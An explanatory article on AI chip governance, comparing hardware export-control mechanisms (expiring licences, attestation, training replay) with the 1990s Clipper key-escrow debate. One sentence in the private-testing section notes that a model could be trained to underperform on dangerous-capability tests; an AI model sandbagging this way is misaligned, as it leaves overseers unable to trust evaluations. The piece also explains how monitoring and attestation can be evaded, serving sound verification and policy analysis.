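# Designing AI Chip Governance to Avoid the Exceptional Access Critique

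## What was the exceptional access critique, and why is it aimed at AI chips?

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China, and researchers and officials have proposed building part of the enforcement into the hardware. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of an AI chip, or of hardware attached to it, that reports how the chip is used or limits what it can do. Proposals include a check on which country a chip is in, a licence that expires after a set amount of computation, and a limit on how fast chips can exchange data.

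Critics reply that the US government tried something similar with encryption in the 1990s, and failed. That policy was a form of exceptional access, which gives an authorised third party, usually a government, a built-in way to read data that would otherwise be secure. It used key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of the keys that unlock people's messages. Security researchers have argued against such schemes ever since. Whether their arguments apply to a chip that limits computing, and may never expose a message, depends on how the old scheme worked and what its critics objected to.

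### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, a chip that would give the public strong encryption for phone calls while preserving the government's ability to wiretap them. Two phones that encrypt a call first agree on a session key, a secret number used to scramble and unscramble the conversation. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, by the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011), describes how Clipper gave the government access to this key. Every chip had its own "unit key", and the government kept a copy. Before two chips could talk, they exchanged a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the sending chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum and the session key, encrypted with the unit key. The chip also encrypted the whole block with another key, common to all Clipper chips. Every call therefore carried a copy of the session key that the government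 could decrypt.

To listen in, agents would record the call along with its access field, decrypt the field's outer layer and read the serial number. They would take that number to two escrow agencies, each of which held one of the two shares needed to reconstruct the unit key. With the unit key they could decrypt the session key, and with the session key, the call. To stop people from using the cipher without the wiretap feature, a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid access field. In 1994 Blaze found that this safeguard was weak. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only about 65,000 possible values. A user could try fake access fields until one passed, then use the cipher with a field that was useless to the government.

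Clipper faded, and so did its successors, which were called "key recovery". Historians dispute why. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin conclude from interviews with eleven participants that industry's fear of losing foreign markets was decisive and that technical criticism had at most a minor effect. Other scholars give Blaze's discovery much of the credit.

### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

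The fullest statement of the technical case came in 2015, after the director of the FBI and the British prime minister had both called for access to encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, many of whom had written a 1997 study of key escrow, replied jointly in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They identify three general problems and a fourth that they think may be the greatest.

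Abelson and colleagues first argue that exceptional access would reverse good security practice. In older systems, a long-lived private key unlocked the session keys, so anyone who stole it could decrypt every recorded message. Companies were replacing these systems with forward secrecy, in which the two ends negotiate a fresh key for each exchange and delete it afterwards. A thief who breaks in can then read only the traffic sent between the breach and its discovery. Escrow is incompatible with this because it requires a way to recover old session keys, and any key that allows this puts the whole archive at risk. They also discuss authenticated encryption, which uses a single temporary key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. A third party who receives that key can forge messages as well as read them.

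The next concern is complexity. Each new feature of a system can interact with the others to create a weakness, and an access requirement for the whole internet would involve hundreds of thousands of developers. The access feature would also be harder to test because police would use it covertly. Even simpler systems had security problems. When the National Security Agency (NSA) examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretap rules, it found problems in every switch that manufacturers submitted.

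The remaining general problem is that exceptional access makes a concentrated target of one key, server or organisation, whose compromise affects every system that depends on it. Anyone who stole a copy of a police key could open everything the police can. Engineers normally protect such a valuable secret by keeping it offline or splitting it among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues argue that the police demand for rapid access would make both precautions impractical. They also cite abuses of lawful wiretap equipment. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the intercept functions of a Vodafone Greece switch to tap about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The operation was discovered only when some text messages failed to arrive. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the tapping of some 6,000 people over a decade.

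Jurisdiction is a further worry. If the United States can demand access, so can Britain and China, and a British developer whose app has Chinese users would have to decide whom to obey. Someone would also have to decide which countries respect the rule of law well enough to take part, who approves each request and who supervises the arrangement. Abelson and colleagues think these questions should be answered before design work starts. They ask for concrete technical requirements that outsiders can analyse, and tell legislators to reject any proposal that comes without them, though they do not claim to have proved that every conceivable scheme must fail.

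Two limits of the argument matter for AI chips. It is about access to communications and stored data, so it does not directly cover a device that withholds performance. Several of its steps also depend on the police wanting access that was fast, covert and available across nearly all products.

### Why governments looked to the chip itself

The case for hardware-enabled mechanisms starts from the weakness of paper-based export controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how smugglers evade these controls. Exporters check a buyer's name against a government blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through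 a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Estimates of the total are rough. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter chip security, cites a figure of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled to China in 2024. There is now less dispute about whether the trade exists. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

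The controls are also blunt. Officials cannot see who holds a chip after export or how it is being used, so the rules cover every chip above a performance threshold, whoever the buyer is. CNAS expects the controls to become blunter as chips and algorithms improve, because a given dangerous capability will require less hardware and a rule meant to block it will have to cover more products and countries. If chips could show their location, or could not join a large training cluster, officials could treat a hospital and a weapons laboratory differently.

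In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, asked industry for technical solutions that would keep controlled chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train the most capable models. It said it could then exempt those products from the controls. In the bureau's example, up to 256 AI chips would be sealed into a group. They could communicate freely with each other, but communication with anything outside the group would be limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in tamper-proof silicon. The limit would still allow small and medium-sized training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, still classes chips with inherent networking limits as something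 that companies could develop but have not.

### Firmware, signatures and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. The chip's maker normally approves it with a signing key, a secret number used to produce a signature on a file. Only someone who has the signing key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. When the chip powers up, a small part of it called the root of trust checks the firmware's signature and blocks any file that fails. Nothing checks the root of trust itself, so the buyer has to trust it.

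Attestation sends information the other way, from the chip to an outsider. The chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity, its software or the work it has done, and a remote party can then verify that statement. These are ordinary commercial tools. Google uses a hardware-based check to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, as CNAS notes, already verify their firmware and block a return to older versions, though probably not well enough to resist an attacker with physical access.

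A thief who steals an escrow key can read messages, including old ones, while a thief who steals a signing key can forge approvals. The difference is smaller if the signing key approves firmware, because malicious firmware with a valid signature could copy data out of a chip or disable it. Signing keys have been stolen in ordinary computing. Abelson and colleagues point out that Stuxnet and Duqu 2, two well-known pieces of malware, relied on code-signing keys that belonged to legitimate companies.

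### Nvidia's objection

The Clipper comparison became prominent in August 2025. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that a Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips. The White House had confirmed that it was considering chip tracking, and members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded to both governments on the company's blog.

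Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hard-coded control is a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres, and the post says a built-in means of disabling them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It presents Clipper as the precedent, saying that researchers found fundamental flaws in it, its design centralised the risk, and the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. The post also rejects the comparison that supporters of chip controls draw with the feature that lets people find or wipe a lost phone, because that feature is optional software under the user's control. It likens a hard-wired kill switch instead to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

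The post conflates backdoors like Clipper's, which let an outsider read data, with kill switches, which let an outsider stop a machine. A design can have either without the other. The post also criticises controls that work remotely and "without user knowledge and consent", but few of the published proposals fit that description. CNAS, for example, says that its expiring licence does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, and that it does not advocate such a power.

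Nvidia has since changed its own practice. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool. The tool is not a kill switch, and customers know about it, but it is no longer the optional, user-controlled software that the 2025 post presented as the proper alternative.

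### Where the comparisons hold

CNAS responded to the Clipper comparison in a working paper eight months before Nvidia made it. CNAS places Clipper at one end of a broad range of designs and Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, at the other. According to CNAS, the Secure Enclave ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device, which deters theft and keeps out unauthorised applications. On this view, "hardware-enabled mechanism" is too broad a category to condemn or approve as a whole.

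Clipper is a fair comparison in three respects. First, an export-control mechanism, like Clipper, serves an outside party whose interests may conflict with those of the device's holder. It must therefore withstand attacks by its own user, which Clipper failed to do. Blaze's method let users escape the government's control, though it did not let eavesdroppers into anyone's calls. A smuggler would want the chip equivalent, and CNAS concedes that commercial mechanisms generally lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Second, if a mechanism has a remote off command, anyone who steals the ability to send that command can halt every chip that accepts it. Third, the jurisdictional worry has already partly come true, since China summoned Nvidia over features that the company says do not exist. American software firms warned in the 1990s that foreign customers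 would refuse escrowed products, and Nvidia has the same commercial reason to worry.

The comparison is weakest on content. Clipper sent a copy of the session key with every call so that someone could read the call. A ceiling on data speed between chips gives nobody any data, and there is no archive of past messages for a stolen key to open, so the objection about forward secrecy barely applies. The police also needed speed and secrecy, while a chip licence can renew on a published schedule with the buyer's full knowledge. Licensing could therefore store keys offline and split them among several holders, the two precautions that Abelson and colleagues thought impractical for police access. The word "exceptional" may not fit either. It comes from a 1996 National Academies report, which used it to stress that such access was not "within the intended bounds of the original transaction". A condition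 that the buyer accepts at the time of sale arguably is within those bounds, though a firmware update that tightens the condition later may not be.

Apple's Secure Enclave supports a narrower claim than CNAS's contrast may suggest. It shows that a company can sell hardware that enforces the maker's rules, and that such hardware can make customers safer. But the Secure Enclave mostly protects owners from thieves and malicious software, so the owner and the maker want the same thing. A smuggled AI chip would have to resist the person who possesses it, who may have help from a state laboratory. Governments can also put pressure on the company that holds the maker's key, even if they have no key of their own. In 2016 the FBI asked Apple to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, and the legal battle that followed ended only because the FBI reportedly found another way in.

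### Four ways to avoid Clipper's faults

Designers who accept the critique have tried to remove the features that made Clipper dangerous. One approach is an offline licence, a signed file that allows a particular chip a fixed amount of work. The chip slows down or stops when it has used up the allowance. Nobody has to send a stop command, so there is none to steal. However, the scheme still needs a key to sign the licences, and an honest user whose renewal fails to arrive loses the use of the chip just as a smuggler does.

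Another approach is to reveal no content. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing a second processor, the guarantee processor, into a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. This processor would let an owner prove a claim about a workload, such as the total computing used in a training run, without handing over the model or the data. This adds hardware and code, which brings back the objection about complexity. The processor could also enforce rules, and the power to set them could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

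A more drastic choice is to use no keys. If a bandwidth limit is set at manufacture and no message can change it, there is no secret for an attacker to steal and no mechanism for a government to misuse. But nobody can correct the limit if it turns out to be wrong. The two best-known versions of the idea don't go this far. The Commerce Department's example put private keys in every device, and CNAS wants the exporter to be able to update the limit, which requires a way to tell genuine updates from forged ones.

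The last is to publish the design. Clipper's cipher and the details of its access field were classified. Blaze's tests were much easier because the NSA had given him a sample card and permission to publish what he found. Otherwise, he would have had to remove the chip from a telephone device and reverse-engineer its connections. Caliptra, an open-source specification for hardware-level protection of chips, comes from an industry consortium that includes almost every large semiconductor and computing firm, and anyone can check it for faults. However, buyers can't tell from a published specification whether the chip they receive was built to match it.

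## How would an AI chip licence that expires work offline?

CNAS and RAND, another American think tank, both proposed expiring licences for AI chips in January 2024. Their reports surveyed many mechanisms and left the details of this one open. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) then worked out the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update.

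"Offline" means the chip checks the licence without a live connection to the issuer, which would normally be a government regulator. If a data centre has no internet connection, its owner could apply by email from another computer and bring in the licence file on a storage device.

### Petrie's firmware design

Each licence is for one specific chip, has its own number, allows a certain number of clock cycles and carries the regulator's signature. A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that sets a processor's pace. Petrie chose cycles as the unit because they closely track how long a chip has been in use and every AI chip can count them. The design only has to turn a chip on or off, so it doesn't need to distinguish one kind of work from another.

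A licensed chip would go through these steps:

1. The chip powers up and performs a secure boot. It checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature and is not older than a minimum version.
2. The firmware looks in local memory for an unused licence. The device identity in the licence must match the chip's own, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be a sensible figure (not a negative one, for instance), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
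3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computing until a valid licence arrives.
4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number and then adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the chip records the number before it grants the allowance, so the owner loses a licence if the power fails between the two. If the chip granted the allowance first, a power failure at that point would let the owner use the same licence again. An owner who loads several licences in advance should notice little, since the chip can move from one to the next.

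The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so nobody can swap it without invalidating the maker's signature. But the maker could sign new firmware that contains a different key or has no licence check, so the regulator's control depends on the maker's cooperation. Petrie would still keep the maker out of licensing decisions, because a company might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. The regulator would judge applications and sign the licences, and the maker would only distribute them from its existing servers.

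### Old firmware, reused licences and stockpiles

Chips sold before the update run firmware that has a genuine signature but no licence check, so checking signatures is not enough to stop owners from running the old firmware. The usual defence is rollback protection, in which the chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up and will not start with anything older. A factory can raise this number on new chips. On chips already in use, the owner has to install the update and raise the number, and can then prove this by attestation.

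Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to update where the law allows. Otherwise they could make the update a condition of the warranty, or of easy approval for future purchases. These incentives should work on a company that wants to keep buying chips, but a smuggler who already has them has no reason to comply. The scheme would therefore be most effective for chips that leave the factory with the new firmware installed. The firmware's developers would also have to test each release thoroughly, because a flaw in an approved version remains usable on any chip that has not been updated to a later one.

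The licence number prevents reuse, provided the owner cannot rewrite the chip's record of past numbers or restore an earlier copy of it. Petrie proposes keeping the record in eFuses, microscopic fuses that cannot be reset once burned. A chip has perhaps only tens or hundreds of bits of eFuse to spare. The device identity prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, as long as the identity is very hard to change.

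Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To limit this, the regulator can ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before sending more. The chip may still hold a few unused licences, and will keep running until they are gone.

Petrie concedes that the firmware version cannot withstand physical tampering, but hopes that such attacks would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Several meters that check each other would add some protection if the chip discarded its remaining allowance when their readings didn't match.

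### How long a licence lasts

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, would use them up in about 6.8 days. At half that speed, the licence would last about 13.6 days, but the chip would do the same total amount of work.

The number of spare fuses limits how short a licence can be. Suppose a chip has 100 spare fuses and burns one for each licence. To run for five years, or about 1,826 days, it needs licences of about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10^15 cycles at the same speed. With only 50 spare fuses, each licence would have to last more than a month.

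Restarts use up the bits faster. In Petrie's minimal design, the meter loses its count when the power goes off, so any unused allowance disappears and the chip has to burn another bit when it comes back on. A chip that restarted every nine days would run out of its 100 bits in about two and a half years. Longer licences would make the bits more likely to last the full five years, but would also let a stolen chip run for longer.

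Petrie describes an alternative for chips without suitable memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data. The owner sends this to the regulator, and the chip accepts only a signed reply to that request. An old reply won't match a new request, so the chip needs no record of past licences. But the owner must contact the regulator at every restart.

### Thousands of separate locks

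*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that moves this exchange from firmware into the chip's circuitry. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are spread across the chip. Each block has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to the issuer, who signs a licence valid only for that number. The block verifies the licence, adds the licensed allowance to its meter and counts down by one for each operation it permits. At zero, it shuts off the part of the chip it controls.

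That part is small but essential. It might add numbers, or send packets of data left or right depending on their address. If some blocks stay off, the chip's results will be wrong, so an attacker would have to get past most of them without damaging the neighbouring circuits. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

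The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, or about 0.5%. Petrie derived this estimate from published circuit sizes, and warns that fitting in thousands of blocks could still complicate the chip's physical layout.

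Random numbers also remove the need for spare fuses. If each of a million chips had 10,000 blocks, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the issuer would sign about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new random number matched any earlier one would be about one in 10^25. Random numbers also leave little scope for stockpiling, because the issuer cannot sign a licence until the block has generated its number.

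A single flaw in the random number generator or the signature method could undermine every block at once, so Petrie suggests putting several types of block on each chip. Some could use a counter instead of random numbers, which would need about 2,000 one-time bits for daily licences over five years. Others could use different cryptography, or none.

The random numbers also create a privacy problem. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about ten kilobytes for each renewal, and acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about leaks. That figure fits a chip with several hundred blocks. At 16 bytes per number, 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes. Even that is far too little to carry a large AI model, but an encryption key takes up only 32 bytes. A well-encrypted secret looks the same as a random number, so an owner could not tell from the output whether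 the blocks were leaking secrets. Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it. With the cruder firmware design, a chip can use licences signed in advance and need not send out any random data.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a different weakness is that the blocks are exposed across the whole surface of the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie relies on the number of blocks to make up for this.

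### RAND's slowdown and CNAS's security module

In RAND's version, which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describe in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the chip drops to 1% of its computing performance when the licence runs out. A job that takes a day on a licensed chip would then take more than three months. The 2,400 chips that a smuggler routed through Malaysia in the case CNAS described would together do the work of about 24 licensed ones. An honest owner whose renewal was late would still have a working machine, though a very slow one, and might be able to save unfinished work.

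*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the RAND scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttling action, each of which could be designed in many ways. The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, or the data that moves to memory or to other chips. The throttle could restrict just one of these. For example, a regulator concerned only about large training runs could license the traffic between chips, so that a single chip without a licence would still work normally. Petrie's clock cycles do not allow such distinctions, but they are relatively easy to count and hard to falsify, and using several measures would mean more parts to secure.

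CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a design that gives the issuer more power. Every high-performance data-centre chip would have a hardened security module. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current operating licence from the maker or a regulator. Users would have to install updates to keep their chips working.

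Compulsory updates let the maker fix a security flaw on every chip still in use. They also let the maker change the rules after the sale, which CNAS counts as an advantage because officials could implement new export regulations through a software update. Petrie's basic licence only lets the regulator grant or refuse more running time, whereas whoever controls the CNAS module's updates could add new restrictions or new kinds of reporting. That is closer to what critics of exceptional access fear, although CNAS says that its approach needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors.

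### Has anyone built one?

All of these designs are still proposals. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. No prototype of an offline licence for AI chips had appeared publicly by early December 2026.

Petrie's 2024 paper estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. That is much shorter than the 18 months to four years CNAS allowed for its module. The firmware estimate may still be about right, but outsiders can't easily test it. Only the maker can sign firmware for its chips, so independent researchers cannot simply load a licensing system onto an H100.

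Many of the parts already exist. Through Intel On Demand, Intel sells licences that unlock certain features of its chips. The H100 has secure boot and rollback protection, so Petrie infers that it also has the protected memory a licence would need, though perhaps not enough of it is free. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) agrees that firmware licences may be possible on current chips.

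The existing meters are less promising. The H100 already counts operations, power and data transfers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these counters weak against a determined adversary. Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Intel's product is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because an Intel customer who cheats gets a feature without paying for it, while a state that defeated an AI chip's licence might gain a military advantage and would spend far more to do so.

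### What the issuer gains

The issuer of a basic licence can refuse to grant the next one. It might refuse a single owner after an inspection found chips missing, or delay everyone's licences if researchers discovered that a new AI system was dangerous. It could not stop a chip that still had licensed time left. If licences lasted 18 days and a chip had just started one with another in reserve, the chip could run for 36 days after the issuer decided to refuse more.

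The issuer gets no access to the owner's data, because the key that signs licences can't decrypt anything. The regulator would learn which chips an applicant has, and might also ask on the application form who owns them, where they are and what they are for. If the regulator requires attestation, it would also see each chip's firmware version and how many licences the chip has used, which shows roughly how long the chip has been running.

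Expiry also needs no remote command. Petrie points out that a smuggled chip may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and cut off from the internet, so nobody can reliably send it an order to stop. With an expiring licence, the smuggler has to get a new licence from the regulator to keep the chip running.

An issuer that can refuse a licence can also set conditions for granting it, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an issuer could renew licences only for chips that report their activity or location. Petrie suggests that later versions of the security blocks could permit only approved models, or keep a signed log of the chip's computations. The licence itself would still expose no data, but an owner might have to hand over information to get one.

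### Is "off by default" a kill switch?

Nvidia describes a kill switch as something that works without the user's knowledge and consent. An expiring licence does not fit that description if the buyer accepts it at the time of sale. The owner knows how much allowance is left, and nobody can turn the chip off before it runs out, not even a thief who has copied the signing key. Consent is more doubtful if a government forces the owners of chips already sold to install the licensing firmware.

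Some of the people who design and advocate these systems nevertheless describe them as switches. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, whose lead author was Petrie, says that licensing is "effectively a remote off-switch" if a chip needs a licence for general use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt AI development after the chips are in use. On this view, it makes little difference whether an authority sends a command or withholds a file, because in both cases the chip stops when the authority decides it should.

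Which answer is more persuasive depends on whom the owner fears. The absence of a stop command does protect owners against hackers, but against the issuer they get only some warning and the time left on the licences they already hold. A foreign government that buys American chips mostly worries about the issuer, and RAND's slowdown would not reassure it much, because a data centre running at 1% of its speed is useless for most purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the main objection to remote disablement is political, since many states will not accept a device that gives another country such leverage over them.

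The Chip Security Act, the American bill on location checks, would apparently not require expiring licences. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's opponents, quotes a clause saying that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and the clause gives a kill switch as an example. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, described a similar rule in March 2026. An expiring licence would fall under such a rule because it hinders a chip's functionality by design. The bill could still lead to a requirement later. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, it would also have the Commerce Department assess whether chips need further mechanisms, including ones that reduce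 performance or act as a kill switch.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a narrower licence, which a chip would need only for particular actions, such as very large training runs. If the issuer refused to renew it, a hospital could go on using its chips as before. But a count of clock cycles cannot show whether a chip is analysing scans or helping to train a huge model, so this kind of licence would need hardware that can determine what the chip is doing.

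## Can a chip prove facts about its workload without revealing the content?

To check that a developer's training runs stay below a limit, a verifier has to learn something about what the chips are doing. The developer will not want to hand over the model, the training data or the code, and a government that demanded them would be asking for something close to exceptional access. Most proposals for avoiding this start with attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about itself, and then add other evidence.

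### From factory key to signed report

Remote attestation takes four steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own private key. The safest method is for the chip to generate the key internally, so that no outside copy ever exists. The maker records the matching public key, which lets outsiders recognise the chip as genuine.
2. When the chip powers up, the root of trust calculates a hash of the firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. The firmware then hashes the software that it loads, and so on. This is called measured boot.
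3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip combines it with the hashes in a report and signs the result. The random number stops the owner from sending in an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the hashes with the values it expects.

Measured boot records what ran and leaves the verifier to judge, without blocking anything as the secure boot in the licensing designs does.

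The report contains only fingerprints of files, so it does not reveal the files. But a fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which file it belongs to. A verifier can recognise a published firmware release this way, but not a developer's private training program unless someone the verifier trusts has already inspected that program.

The measurements usually come from a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that its operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Cloud companies sell this protection as "confidential computing", which lets customers process private data on rented machines without showing it to the machines' owner.

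### Software, quantity and properties

The easiest claim to support is that a particular piece of software ran. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab is trying to document a whole training run. Keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software present at the start. They also sign a temporary key, which then signs all the code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the complete log can check it against the developer's account. However, the complete log reveals the content, and the developer can still do other work without logging it.

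Proving a claim about the amount of computing requires a meter whose readings the chip signs. The readings are simple to add up, but it is harder to decide which ones belong to the same workload. In one of Petrie and Aarne's examples, a developer claims to be using 80% of a data centre to serve customers and 20% for training, but is using all of it to train one model. A developer could also present one long run as several unrelated short ones. To catch either trick, the meter has to track which computations contributed to which model.

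The most ambitious claims are about the training itself, such as whether the data included material on weapons or whether the model passed a safety test. O'Gara and colleagues, in a report from a 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, think confidential computing could let developers prove such claims without exposing their data. This works only if a program can check the claim. A program can count training data or compare a test score with a threshold, but nobody has a definition of "safe" precise enough to check automatically.

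Private testing is the most developed example. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reports that researchers have used existing confidential computing to prototype an evaluation that hides the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer, so that both learn only the result. The result may still be misleading, because a developer could train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.

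### How far can a verifier trust the signature?

Chipmakers developed trusted execution environments mainly to protect customers from malicious software and cloud company staff, not to resist an operator who may keep the machine in a private building for years. O'Gara and colleagues point out that existing devices lack the physical security to resist such an operator. Researchers have also found flaws that leak information without physical tampering.

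In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server recover secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including a key that signs attestations. With a stolen key, an attacker could also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's confidential computing, which depends on the host processor. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to resist such physical attacks.

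That is a reasonable answer to a customer who rents a machine in a guarded data centre. It does little for a government that wants to verify what a rival state does with its own chips, since the rival has unrestricted physical access to them. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne similarly thought that software running in trusted execution environments might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide, but probably not against a sophisticated state.

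Attestation can still make cheating harder. If every chip has its own key, a stolen key can forge reports for only one chip, and hiding a run on 10,000 chips would mean extracting thousands of keys. Inspectors would need to catch only one case of tampering, but an attack that does no damage may leave no trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends security cameras in data centres, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

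Scale has been a separate problem. In early 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing worked within a single server, while large training runs use thousands. The H100 could encrypt its traffic with the main processor but not the much faster traffic between AI chips. In January 2026, Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, as its first product to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including the links between chips. A run on 10,000 chips would still fill about 139 such racks, so the verifier would need to combine reports from all of them and confirm that none was missing.

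### Replaying a sample of the training

A developer could instead keep detailed private records and let the verifier test small parts of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) works out how this might operate between hostile states.

At random moments, firmware on each chip would briefly pause the work and hash the part of the model in the chip's memory. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step, so a snapshot of them is a fingerprint of the training up to that point. The chip would store the hash, and the developer would keep the snapshot and a "training transcript" containing the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the weights. The verifier would initially receive only hashes of these records.

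Inspectors later pick chips at random and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights. Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring copies of the weights. For each pair, it repeats the training steps from the earlier copy and checks that the result is close to the later one. An exact match is unlikely because small hardware differences accumulate even when the steps are repeated faithfully.

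It takes few inspections to catch a very large run, because the run occupies so many chips. Shavit's calculations cover developers who use at least twice the compute limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer owns 100,000 chips of the H100's speed. Doing the half of the run beyond the limit over a year would take about 4,030 of them, or 4%. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 4,030 will hold one from the past month, so each inspection has a 3.8% chance of finding evidence. The chance that n inspections all miss is 0.962^n, which falls to 10% after about 60 inspections. For the same odds of catching a run the size of GPT-3, which used 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the developer would need to undergo about 24,300 inspections a year.

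These figures hold only if inspectors can recognise a false transcript, a problem Shavit leaves open. A developer might falsely claim, for instance, that the weights in a snapshot were the random numbers with which training began. Requiring developers to generate their starting weights from a short published recipe would block that trick. They could also submit a hash of the data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. But in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so much of the data does not exist in advance. Researchers have defeated some earlier methods of checking training records, and a state might spend more on a convincing forgery than it spent on the training run.

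Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to tell this work apart from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first.

### A cluster that both sides trust

Whoever runs the replay needs the real data and weights, so Shavit proposes using a neutral cluster, a set of chips that the developer and the verifier both trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer brings in the records, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes submitted earlier and runs the replay. The verifier learns only whether the checks succeeded. The same cluster could run agreed tests on the finished model.

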